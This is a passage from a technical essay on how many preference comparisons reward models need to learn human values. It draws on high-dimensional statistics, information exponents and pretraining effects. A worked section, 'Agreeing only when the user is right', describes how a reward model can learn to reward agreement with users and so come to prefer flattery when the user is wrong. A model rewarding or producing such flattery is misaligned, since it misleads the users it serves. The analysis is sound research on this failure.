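The formula is also unreliable for some distance above the limit. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, a ratio that would count as safe by many textbooks' standards. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. For features with no real effect, the typical error was 4.75 in the simulation's units, while the classical formula gives 2.66. The two distortions partly offset each other in detection, because real weights are inflated too. The ratio of a real weight to its error falls by only about 16%, which is like losing 30%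 of the comparisons.

The overconfidence is more harmful. Weights that are 1.5 times too large don't change the ranking of responses, but they make moderate preferences look stronger than they are. In RLHF, this has the same effect as reducing the penalty λ by a third. With ten observations per feature instead of five, the inflation falls to 1.17, and it disappears as d/n approaches zero. For 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, d/n is about 0.08, so the classical formula is a reasonable approximation as long as preferences are not too decisive.

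### Directions that stand out without labels

A different limit applies when researchers don't know which direction corresponds to a value and look for it in the responses themselves. Suppose the feature differences have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is γ. A natural approach is to compute the sample covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, and take the direction in which the data vary most.

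This can fail because chance makes some directions look more variable than others. With 4,096 features and 5,000 comparisons, pure noise with a true variance of 1 will contain a direction with a sample variance of about 3.6. The real direction has to stand out from that. The mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found the threshold, which Monasson (2016), in *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information*, states in a simple form. The top direction in the sample carries information about the real one only if

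(γ − 1)² > d/n.

Below the threshold, the two directions are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, as two random directions would be. For 4,096 features, the threshold for γ is 1.91 with 5,000 comparisons and 1.29 with 50,000.

Rare values are harder to detect by this standard. A feature that differs by a units in a share c of the pairs adds about ca² to the variance, where a unit is the standard deviation of the noise. With 5,000 comparisons, a feature that differs in 90% of pairs must differ by at least 1.0 units to pass the threshold, while one that differs in 2% of pairs must differ by at least 6.7. With 50,000 comparisons, these minimum differences fall to 0.6 and 3.8 units.

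An estimate can still be inaccurate past the threshold. The standard measure of accuracy is the squared overlap between the estimated direction and the real one, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. When γ is 2, the squared overlap is about 0.10 with 5,000 comparisons and 0.85 with 50,000.

This threshold does not depend on the labels. Length would dominate the covariance matrix even if annotators didn't care about it, and a value they care about intensely won't show up if responses vary no more along it than along any other direction. The threshold therefore concerns which properties researchers could discover from the responses alone. It does not set a minimum number of comparisons for a reward model, which is also trained on the labels.

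Preference labels can reveal a direction that the covariance matrix never will because it has no extra variance (γ = 1). Averaging the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses gives an estimate of this direction, which is Moya and colleagues' μ. If a difference of one standard deviation along the direction moves choices to 60–40, the squared overlap between the estimate and the real direction is about 0.04 with 5,000 comparisons, 0.32 with 50,000 and 0.90 with a million. The estimate improves slowly as n grows relative to d, with no sharp threshold.

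Even without labels, the threshold applies to only one method. Miolane (2019), in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*, notes that this method ignores anything already known about the direction, and studies the best performance any method could achieve. In Monasson's example with γ = 1.5, the threshold is d/n = 0.25, but he calculates that a method that favours directions concentrated on a few coordinates can recover such a direction even at d/n = 0.4. So a value should be easier to find if the network represents it in a few coordinates rather than thousands.

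### Using paired data

A label is a single number, but developers could collect richer data with each comparison, such as the annotator's written reasons. The features of the responses and the features of the reasons would then form two long lists of numbers with a common cause, which is whatever the annotator noticed. *Better Together* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2026) studies when such a shared signal is detectable, although it doesn't discuss reward models.

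Call the two lists X and Y, and let q_X and q_Y be the number of features in each divided by the number of pairs. The signal adds variance a² along one direction of X and b² along one direction of Y. The cross-covariance matrix records how each feature in X varies with each feature in Y, and leaves out how features vary within the same list. When Y is much longer than X, the signal shows up in this matrix if

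ab > √(q_Y(q_X + √q_X)).

The condition depends on the product ab, so a strong signal in one list can compensate for a weak one in the other. Looking at each list separately gives no such help, because a² must exceed q_X + √q_X and b² must exceed q_Y + √q_Y. (These limits are stricter than the threshold above because Swain and colleagues use a simplified model, which adds the signal directly to the sample covariance.)

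One of their examples has 100 pairs, with 100 features in X and 2,000 in Y, and b is 2.5, about half of what it would take to find the signal in Y alone. The cross-covariance reveals the signal once a exceeds about 2.5. Joining the two lists and analysing them together requires an a of about 4.4, even though the joint matrix contains all the information in the cross-covariance. This is because 2,000 features measured 100 times produce many chance correlations with one another, which the cross-covariance leaves out.

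For a reward model, the second list has to contain information about what annotators valued. The two responses to a prompt would not work well as X and Y, because they share little beyond the prompt and the value is in their differences. Annotators' written reasons might work better, but only for differences they noticed.

### How sharp the thresholds are

Both kinds of threshold are exact only with infinitely many features and comparisons. Candès and Sur prove that the transition between a best fit existing and not existing happens over a range of d/n that shrinks as 1/√n. For covariance matrices, Swain and colleagues note that a signal slightly below the threshold can sometimes be detected by luck.

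The correction can be much larger. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies covariance matrices in which some samples count for more than others. If samples with weights close to the maximum are rare enough, the overlap with the real direction can jump at the threshold instead of rising gradually from zero. In finite datasets of this kind, the signal is often recoverable well below the threshold, but the results vary strongly between datasets. Two preference datasets of the same size, drawn in the same way, could then differ in whether a value shows up at all. It is unclear how often real preference data meet this condition. The weights p(1 − p) in the error formula usually don't, because many comparisons have weights close to the maximum of 1/4.

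In some settings the detection threshold hardly matters. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, studied how the parameters of small language models change during training, taking about ten successive updates at a time. Even the weakest component of those updates was roughly 9 to 300 times above the threshold, so noise did not limit learning. Parameter updates differ from preference data, though, and each set had only about ten samples of roughly 100 million numbers each. Xu expects the threshold to matter with only about a thousand dimensions, many more samples or much stronger noise, and preference data are closer to that description. The result is still a reason not to assume that a threshold matters just because it can be calculated.

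The figure of 4,096 is doubtful for a similar reason. The calculations above assume that responses vary equally in all directions but one, while Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy far fewer dimensions. If only 100 directions varied appreciably, a linear reward model would stop being able to fit random labels perfectly after hundreds of comparisons instead of thousands, and γ would have to exceed only 1.14 with 5,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for a single rare value would stay the same, because it depends on how often responses differ in that value, not on d.

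### Which values fail first

For fixed features, theory predicts that the smaller a value's cw², the more trouble a reward model will have learning it. This quantity is small when the two responses rarely differ on the value (small c) or when the value has little influence on the labels when they do (small w). Developers can estimate both factors before training. For honesty, they can estimate c by having careful judges score a sample of pairs, and w by looking at ordinary annotators' votes on the pairs that differ. If honesty turned out to need 38,000 comparisons and the dataset had 5,000, they could predict that the model's weight on honesty would be unreliable.

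Developers could not predict from a shortage of comparisons that the weight on honesty would be zero, or even too low. The shortage makes the error larger in both directions, so some reward models trained on too few comparisons would overvalue honesty. A consistent bias against a value has other causes. Developers can tell the two problems apart by training several reward models on separate samples of comparisons. A weight on honesty that varies widely between the models suggests too little data, while a consistently low weight suggests a bias.

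The ranking's greatest weakness is that it treats the features as fixed, although training usually changes them. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give what they describe as the first error bound for a Bradley–Terry reward learned by a neural network. But the bound is on average error, which can be small even when a model is badly wrong about a value that matters in only 2% of pairs. And if no weighted sum of the network's existing features corresponds to honesty, training has to create suitable features from the same limited set of comparisons, when doing so can take far more than 38,000.

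## Directions that a network cannot easily find

When training can change a network's features, it must do more than fit weights. It has to find, among all the directions in its input, the few that matter to annotators. Theorists study this problem in a simplified form, the *single-index model*, in which the label depends on the input x only through one hidden direction θ:

y = g(θ·x) + noise.

Here x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, and θ has length 1. The label is g(z), where z = θ·x is the input's position along θ. For a reward model, x stands for the network's representation of a prompt and a response, θ might be the direction of honesty, and g describes how the reward depends on honesty. A *multi-index model* has several hidden directions, and the label can depend on how they combine.

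*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that brute-force search, which tries every direction on a fine grid, can find θ with a number of examples proportional to d. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d. An efficient algorithm may need far more examples, and how many depends on the shape of g.

### The information exponent

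Suppose training starts from a random direction w. Its overlap with θ, m = w·θ, is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. *Weak recovery* means finding a direction with a clearly larger overlap. This requires some information in the labels about which way to turn w.

The strength of the hint depends on how g breaks down into Hermite polynomials. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Each averages zero over the bell curve and is uncorrelated with the others. For example, z times z³ − 3z is z⁴ − 3z², which averages 3 − 3 = 0. The *information exponent* of g is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial that g correlates with.

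If the exponent is 1, the reward has an overall upward or downward trend along θ. If it is 2, the reward has no such trend, but the extremes differ from the middle, as when people like a moderate amount of something. The function z³ − 3z has exponent 3. It rises until z = −1, falls until z = 1 and then rises again, and the best straight line through it is flat. Plain z³ has exponent 1 because it correlates with z.

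A high exponent makes the initial signal tiny. If w has overlap m with θ, the order-k polynomials of w·x and θ·x have correlation mᵏ. Turning w slightly towards θ therefore increases the correlation at a rate proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. With d = 1,000, a random start typically gives m ≈ 0.03, so mᵏ⁻¹ is 1 for k = 1 and about 0.001 for k = 3.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, show how this leads to a number of examples. The gradient from a single example has length of about √d, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions. Averaging over n examples reduces that noise to √(d/n), so the averaged gradient has an overlap with θ of about mᵏ⁻¹√(n/d). To be useful, this must exceed the overlap m that w already has, which requires

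n > d / m²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾.

With m = 1/√d, the right-hand side is dᵏ⁻¹, which is the rate for *online* training, where each example is used once. According to *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026), Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples are both necessary and sufficient for k above 2. For k = 1 or 2, roughly d examples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

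| k | Example | Signal at a random start | Examples for online training | Examples for the best efficient correlation-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers are for d = 1,000 and leave out constant and logarithmic factors. With 4,096 dimensions, online training at exponent 3 would take about 17 million examples.

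Many earlier lower bounds applied to modified versions of gradient descent, with artificial noise or with weights confined to a sphere. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove that the online rate is a lower bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a broad set of networks, including deep ones. When the signal is weak, noise dominates each update and moves the weights roughly equally in all d directions, so their overlap with θ stays near 1/√d for a very long time. The proof requires that rare, extreme gradients don't dominate training.

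Learning a direction can still take far fewer examples than relying on generic fixed features. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that methods whose features treat all directions alike need about d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q. For z³ − 3z, that is about a billion examples when d is 1,000.

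### Getting more out of the same labels

The online rate is a limit on only one way of training. Wei and colleagues add random noise to gradient descent and average the weights over the whole run. The weights stay almost perpendicular to θ throughout, but their average points towards it. This method, followed by ordinary online training, needs about d^(k/2) examples, which is the rate in the last column of the table.

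Transforming the labels can help even more. For example, if y = z³ − 3z without noise, we can replace each label with 1 when it exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. Since z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², y exceeds 2 exactly when z does. The new label trends upward along θ, so its information exponent is 1 instead of 3.

Damian and colleagues define the *generative exponent* as the lowest information exponent that can be achieved by transforming the labels. They prove that, when this exponent is k\*, a broad class of efficient algorithms that work from noisy averages over the data need at least about d^(k\*/2) examples, and they give an algorithm that matches this bound. For any polynomial g, the generative exponent is at most 2, so about d examples suffice however high the information exponent is. Some functions remain difficult, such as z²exp(−z²), which peaks one unit either side of the average, falls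 away elsewhere, and has a generative exponent of 4. When Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network on this function with a specially designed gradient method, the number of examples it needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts.

Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent can transform the labels by itself when it uses the same examples more than once. The first step on an example changes the weights by an amount that depends on its label. In the second step, the network's response to that example depends on the changed weights, so the label passes through the network's nonlinear function. In their experiment, a network with 1,024 neurons learned z³ − 3z from roughly d examples when it trained on the same batch for 16,384 steps. Online training failed to achieve even weak recovery with more than d² examples.

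A simple argument, which these papers don't apply to reward models, suggests that letting a reward model see each comparison several times would not lower the exponent. A comparison label has only two possible values, so any function of it is a straight line through two points. Transforming the label can therefore rescale it or flip it but cannot create a new correlation, so the generative exponent equals the information exponent. Two votes on the same pair contain more information than one. If each vote goes to the first response with probability p, both do so with probability p², and p² can correlate with a direction that p doesn't correlate with. Repeated votes could therefore make some directions easier to find in principle, though they add little if every annotator skims.

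### Trivial, easy and hard directions

When there are several hidden directions, some can be much easier to find than others. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by what an algorithm can learn from n = αd examples, where α is fixed and d is very large. The paper analyses approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimates of the directions and of each example's position along them. For a fixed number of steps, this algorithm is provably the best of the methods that use only gradient-like information, so its limits also apply to gradient descent.

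A direction is *trivial* if the average position along it depends on the label. The algorithm then finds it in one step for any α above zero. A direction is *easy* if the average does not depend on the label but the spread, or the way two directions vary together, does. It becomes learnable once α passes a threshold. A direction is *hard* if none of these depends on the label, and then no fixed α is enough to learn it.

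The standard hard case is parity. Suppose the label is the sign of z₁z₂, which is positive when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. Neither direction predicts the label alone, but the two are correlated among examples with the same label. Both directions are therefore easy, with a threshold of α = π²/4, or about 2,500 examples for d = 1,000. If the label is instead the sign of z₁z₂z₃, it gives no information about any single direction or pair, so all three directions are hard and the threshold is infinite.

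Having only the sign makes learning much harder. If the label is the full product z₁z₂z₃, then α ≈ 3.7 is enough. Large products come from examples where all three positions are far from zero, so the size of the label shows how the positions spread, which a single preference vote does not.

If the features are known and the labels contain no errors, solving a system of equations recovers a parity efficiently, however many features it combines. This doesn't help much in practice, because annotators often make errors and one mislabelled example can ruin the method.

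Troiani and colleagues prove their results for easy directions assuming that the algorithm starts with a little information about them. They have not proved that it also succeeds from a completely random start, but their simulations with d = 500 support this conjecture.

### Staircases

A hard direction can become easy once the network has found another one. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026) give the example y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z is +1 or −1, the sign of the input's position along one direction. An efficient method that looks for all three directions at once has to use the three-way product and needs about d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. A method that first finds z₁ from its standalone term needs only about 1,000. Once it has found z₁, it can recover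 z₂z₃, an ordinary two-way parity, from the rest of the label.

Troiani and colleagues observed such a staircase in simulations with y = z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃). As α increased, the algorithm found z₁ at about 0.575, then z₂ and z₃ together at π²/4 (about 2.47). Whether a staircase exists can depend on the training method. If the fourth Hermite polynomial replaces z₁², message passing still needs a number of examples proportional to d, while online gradient descent needs about d².

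The lowest exponent can therefore be a poor guide to the total number of examples needed. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, Ren and Lee (2025) study a sum of P functions, each with its own direction, whose Hermite expansions have a second-order term and no terms between that and order L. The second-order term identifies the P-dimensional space containing the directions, but not the directions themselves. An analysis that ignores this term predicts that online training needs about P·dᴸ⁻¹ examples. Ren and Lee prove that about d·Pᴸ⁻¹ are enough, because training first finds the space and then searches within it. With d = 1,000, P = 10 and L = 4, that is roughly a million examples instead of ten billion.

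### Agreeing only when the user is right

The following example applies these papers' definitions to a value that reward models are supposed to learn, though the example itself appears in none of them. A user makes a claim and asks for confirmation. Let a be +1 if the response agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. Let u be +1 if the user is right and −1 if not. Agreeing is good only when the user is right, so the reward is a × u. Every comparison pairs an agreeing response with a disagreeing one, and the annotators always choose correctly.

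If users are right half the time, the agreeing response wins half the comparisons, so agreement alone has no correlation with the reward. Whether the user is right can't predict the winner by itself either, because it is the same for both responses. Only the two together predict the winner, so this is a two-way parity.

If users are right 80% of the time, u averages 0.6, and the reward splits into two parts:

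a × u = 0.6a + a(u − 0.6).

Agreement now has its own term, which makes it a trivial direction. It predicts 80% of the labels, and by the test used in the earlier worked count, about 19 comparisons would be enough to detect it. The reward model learns agreement first. If it learns nothing else, it is 80% accurate but prefers flattery every time the user is wrong.

The best model that uses agreement alone scores the agreeing response 1.39 points higher and reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. Training still rewards learning more, because the loss can fall further only if the model takes into account whether the user is right. Once the network represents agreement (a), the second term of the reward provides a direct signal about whether the user is right (u). Agreement is therefore both a shortcut and a first step toward learning correctness.

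The difference is greater if the network has to work out whether the user is right. Let c be +1 if the user says that a statement is true, and f be +1 if it really is true (each is −1 otherwise). The user is right when c and f match, so the reward is a × c × f, where a represents agreement with the user. If all three are balanced and independent, this is a three-way parity, and for d = 1,000 online training would need about a million comparisons. If users are right 80% of the time, the network quickly learns agreement and then has to learn only the two-way parity of c and f, which is easy. More accurate users make the correct rule easier to find, but they also make agreement the first thing the model learns. If training stops early, or if too few comparisons involve a mistaken user, the model may learn only to reward agreement.

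### A theorem about neural reward models

Most of this theory concerns prediction in general. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to a reward model that learns its own features. The true reward is g(θ·x), where g is a polynomial with an upper bound, and the model is trained on this reward with a little added noise. The model is a two-layer network whose neurons start in random directions. Online gradient descent first turns those directions while the second layer stays fixed. Training then freezes the directions and fits the second layer.

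Unusually, each example has weight exp(y/T), where y is its observed reward and T is a temperature, so high-reward examples count for more. Higuchi and colleagues chose these weights because the trained policy will favour high-reward responses, which makes errors on those responses matter most.

The weights also transform the labels. At the start of training, the part of the gradient that contains information about θ depends on the label through

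y·exp(y/T) = y + y²/T + y³/(2T²) + …

This sum contains every power of the label y. Suppose g is −(z⁴ − 6z² + 3), which has an information exponent of 4. When d is 1,000, online training without weights would take about a billion examples. But y² correlates with z² − 1, so the weighted label has an information exponent of 2, and about T²d examples are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

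The general theorem says that a constant fraction of the neurons achieve weak recovery after about

T^(2(I−1)) · d^max(k\*−1, 1)

examples, where k\* is the generative exponent of g and I is the lowest power of g that attains it. Since g is a polynomial, k\* is at most 2 and the second factor is simply d. Getting a neuron's overlap with θ up to 1 − ε then takes about T^(2(I−1))·d/ε² examples.

The proof has three steps. First, by definition of the generative exponent, no transformation of the label can correlate with a Hermite polynomial of order below k\*, so all signals of lower order are zero. Second, the powers below I in the series above contribute nothing at order k\*, which leaves a signal proportional to 1/T^(I−1). Third, existing results on online training give the number of examples needed, which grows as the inverse square of this signal.

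The temperature T has to be above a threshold that doesn't grow with the dimension d. Earlier proofs needed a temperature that rose with d, which would make the weights nearly equal and remove most of their benefit. If T is too low, a few high-reward examples dominate training before the network has found θ. Higuchi and colleagues suggest learning the features at a high temperature and lowering it only afterwards. Even then, their bounds on the loss from errors in the fitted reward rise as the policy's own temperature falls.

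The theorem is encouraging about missed values because a network can learn a reward from only about d examples even when the reward depends on θ in a complicated way. But the theorem assumes that the training data are noisy scores, not comparisons, and developers don't usually weight comparisons exponentially. Such weights would also affect comparison labels differently, because y·exp(y/T) has only two values if y does.

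### What the rival response does

Comparisons transform the reward in a different way, before the label exists. This inference isn't in Higuchi and colleagues' paper, but it takes only a short calculation. At the start of training, when the network scores all responses about equally, each comparison moves the score of the winner up and the score of the loser down by the same amount. Averaged over many comparisons, the push on a response with true reward r is proportional to S(r) − 1/2, where

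S(r) = the average of σ(r − r′) over rival responses with reward r′.

S(r) is the response's Borda count. It always increases with r, but it flattens at both ends because a response's win rate must stay between 0 and 1. Training therefore initially favors directions that correlate with S(r) rather than r.

Training on votes instead of rewards can lower the information exponent. Suppose the reward is z³ − 3z and annotators always choose the response with the higher reward. The correlation between z and the reward is zero, but the correlation between z and winning is about −0.23, so the exponent falls from 3 to 1. The correlation with winning is negative because about 92% of responses have z between −1.73 and 1.73, where the reward is positive for negative z and negative for positive z. The few responses outside this range have rewards extreme enough to cancel the negative correlation in the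 rewards, but not in the votes, because a response with an enormous reward wins barely more often than one with a moderately high reward.

Early in training, a model can find the direction but learn only the downward trend along it. It then gives its highest scores to responses with very negative z, which are the worst in this example, while the best have z above 2. Training has to continue until the model also learns the curve.

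Inattention weakens the correlation between z and winning. When preferences are very weak, σ and S are both almost straight lines, and the correlation shrinks with the cube of the attention multiplier. Halving attention then cuts the correlation by a factor of eight, so finding the direction this way takes 64 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a feature with a simple upward trend.

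The rival response can't make some directions easier to find. If people want a moderate amount of something and the reward is symmetric around the average response, S(r) is symmetric too, and the exponent remains at least 2. The calculation also assumes the rival is drawn independently, but two responses to the same prompt usually have a lot in common.

### How far the theory reaches

A direction has a high exponent only if its low-order correlations with the reward cancel exactly. If people prefer a moderate amount of some quality but their ideal is slightly above the average response, the reward has a small upward trend and its exponent is 1. Training needs about d/ρ² examples to find a direction whose trend has correlation ρ. This is fewer than the d² that the online rate gives for exponent 3 when ρ exceeds 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,000. Real preferences rarely produce such exact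 cancellation, so a value's exponent probably matters less than the size of its weak low-order correlations.

The theory also simplifies the inputs. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz extend it from the bell curve to any distribution that looks the same in all directions, but representations of text don't have this symmetry. The number of dimensions that matter may also be much smaller than d. With 100 dimensions instead of 1,000, online training at exponent 3 would need about 10,000 examples instead of a million. The rates also describe how training requirements grow with d but give little information about the constant factors, so even a correct exponent could give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

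Many lower bounds assume that an algorithm sees only averages of the data, with noise that an adversary may choose. Barzilai and Shamir list problems where this assumption makes the predictions too pessimistic. For example, ordinary gradient descent can learn parities if it trains a network built for that purpose, although the standard argument implies that it should fail. Their lower bound avoids the assumption, but it covers only training that uses each example once.

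The assumption of a random start matters most for reward models, because developers start from a pretrained language model, which may already represent much of what annotators care about. According to Ren and Lee, online training spends most of its examples on the initial search, when w is still almost perpendicular to θ. In the formula n > d/m²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾, raising the initial overlap m from 0.03 to 0.3 reduces the number of examples needed at exponent k = 3 from about a million to about 11,000.

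None of these papers estimates an exponent for honesty, tact or any other named human value. To do so, researchers would have to collect careful judges' scores of many responses for that value, then test how the scores depend on the network's representation. If some weighted sum of the features correlates with the scores, the exponent is 1, and the theory predicts no special difficulty in finding the direction. The result would apply only to that network, because the same value can have an exponent of 1 in one representation and 3 in another.

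## What pretraining makes easy to learn

A pretrained language model's representation can make a hard direction easy to learn. In the example of the user who wants a claim confirmed, the reward was a × c × f, where a is whether the response agrees, c is whether the user says the statement is true, and f is whether it is true. If the network represents these three features only separately, online training needs about a million comparisons in 1,000 dimensions to learn their product, a three-way parity.

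Suppose the pretrained network also has a linear feature for "the user's claim is true", meaning that some weighted sum of its coordinates equals c × f. The reward is then a two-way parity of a and this feature, for which the threshold was about 2,500 examples. If the network instead has a linear feature for "what this response asserts is true", that feature is the reward itself. A response asserts something true when it agrees with a correct user or contradicts a mistaken one, so the feature equals a × c × f. The information exponent falls to 1, and roughly 1,000 comparisons are enough. People's values and labels are the same in all three cases, and only the representation differs.

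### When the input favours a direction

A pretrained network may represent a value less neatly than this. Its features might vary unusually strongly along a direction v that only partly lines up with θ, the direction annotators reward. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works out how much this partial alignment helps. In its model, the input has variance 1 + κ along v and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to v, where κ is the spike strength. The alignment, A = |θ·v|, is 1 when the two directions coincide and about 1/√d when they are unrelated.

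Their proof measures the initial overlap m between the network's weights and θ after stretching each direction by its standard deviation. Stretching pulls both the weights and θ towards v, and therefore towards each other. Learning succeeds with about d/m²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ examples, where k is the information exponent, which gives three cases:

- If κA < 1, the spike makes no difference, and the number of examples is about dᵏ.
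- If κA > 1 but κA² < 1, the number is about d·(d/(κA)²)ᵏ⁻¹, so strength and alignment both help.
- If κA² > 1, the number is about d·(d/κ)ᵏ⁻¹, and better alignment brings no further gain.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also consider starting the weights at v instead of at random. Estimating v requires only unlabelled data, so this is a simple model of pretraining. The table gives the results for d = 1,000 and k = 3, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

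| Spike strength κ | Random start, A = 1 | Random start, A = 0.2 | Start at v, A = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 million | 1 billion | 39,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 63 million | 6,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers in the table are conservative upper bounds. Without a spike they give dᵏ, while online training needs only dᵏ⁻¹. How the numbers compare with each other is therefore more informative than their exact values. A good starting point helps far more than a strong spike, even when its overlap with the right direction is only 0.2.

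The savings also depend on the training method. The table assumes that each gradient step corrects for the unequal variances (preconditioning). Without that correction, the bounds grow by a factor of κ², which at exponent 3 cancels the entire benefit of a perfectly aligned spike for a random start. Plain gradient descent on weights of fixed length can do even worse. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for moderate spikes, the weights stay almost perpendicular to θ even with perfect alignment and unlimited data. Moving the weights towards v makes the network's outputs larger, which raises the loss, and near a random start this increase outweighs the weak signal in the labels. A normalisation step similar to a commonly used one removes the problem.

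This theory applies equally to values and surface features. If a language model's representation varies more with length than with honesty, the spike makes length easier to learn than honesty.

### Eliciting what the model already represents

Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* focuses on what a pretrained model brings to fine-tuning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that a strong pretrained model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels often outperforms the weaker model. Reward modelling has a similar structure if we think of annotators as the weak supervisor and the pretrained network as the strong student.

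Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse the case of one hidden direction with an information exponent of at least 3. From a random start, a number of examples proportional to d is too few even if every label is correct. Pretraining helps by placing the weights inside a region around the target. There, the pull towards the target is at least

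μD² − φD,

where D is the distance to the target, μ measures how sharply the loss curves, and φ is the bias that the supervisor's errors add to the gradient. This is positive only while D exceeds φ/μ, so training improves the student up to a point and then stalls. More labels from the same supervisor do not move that point.

Yao and colleagues can prove this only for a tiny region, with a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the network's activation function. In their simulations, the region extends to about 50 degrees. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 88 degrees from the target, so it falls outside the region in both cases. They also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their weak supervisors, later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. Success correlated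 with how strongly a checkpoint encoded concepts as linear directions. That fits the theory, but many things improve during pretraining, and any of them would show the same correlation.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) applies the idea directly to reward models. The true reward is a sum of functions, one per task, each depending on its own direction. The strong model is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each task's direction to a subspace of s dimensions out of d. A small weak model has already learned one target task almost perfectly. The strong model generates inputs that lie mostly in that task's subspace, the weak model scores them, and training replaces each score y with y·exp(y).

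Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target group's neurons get close to the right direction in about s^1.5 steps, a number that does not depend on the full dimension d. With d = 1,024, s = 128 and an information exponent of 4, this is about 1,400 steps, compared with about a billion for online training that starts without the subspace. In their simulation with these values, well-placed neurons reached an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, while ordinary fine-tuning had not finished after 20 million.

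Part of that saving would not carry over to comparisons. The transformation y·exp(y) lowers the effective exponent from 4 to 2, but only because the weak model gives graded scores instead of votes. If the inputs stay within the subspace but the exponent remains 4, the online rate gives s³, or about 2 million, which is still roughly 500 times fewer than a billion.

The proof also depends on other strong assumptions: the target function must be symmetric around zero, the weak model's error can be at most about 1/√s, and inputs must rarely fall outside the subspace. The proof covers only the neurons' directions, so it does not show that the finished reward is accurate.

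In the simulation, ordinary fine-tuning on the target task also changed the neurons for a second task, whose direction had an overlap of 0.3 with the target direction. It moved those neurons towards the target direction, to an overlap of about 0.8, before the target task's own neurons had converged. Awano and Suzuki's procedure left the second task's neurons in place. If real reward models behave like this, training on comparisons about one value could erase a related value learned in pretraining. Awano and Suzuki think other training methods could avoid this damage by penalising large changes.

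### Love and freedom

If the starting point matters this much, reward models built from different language models should differ even when developers train them on the same comparisons. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. The researchers used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (the words and word fragments it processes) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The model built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the model built from Meta's Llama to variants of "freedom".

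Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) quantified this observation in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They classified words using psychologists' dictionaries of *agency* (success, ability, freedom) and *communion* (love, family, friendship). For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper calls a medium effect.

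Llama-based models favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families therefore favored communion over agency, but Llama-based models did so by a smaller margin.

The ten models also differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. But two results make size or training data an unlikely explanation for the split. Gemma and Llama already show the same split in the probabilities they assign to these words before anyone trains a reward model from them. And when Christian and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, using models from 1 to 70 billion parameters,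 Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love" in every pairing.

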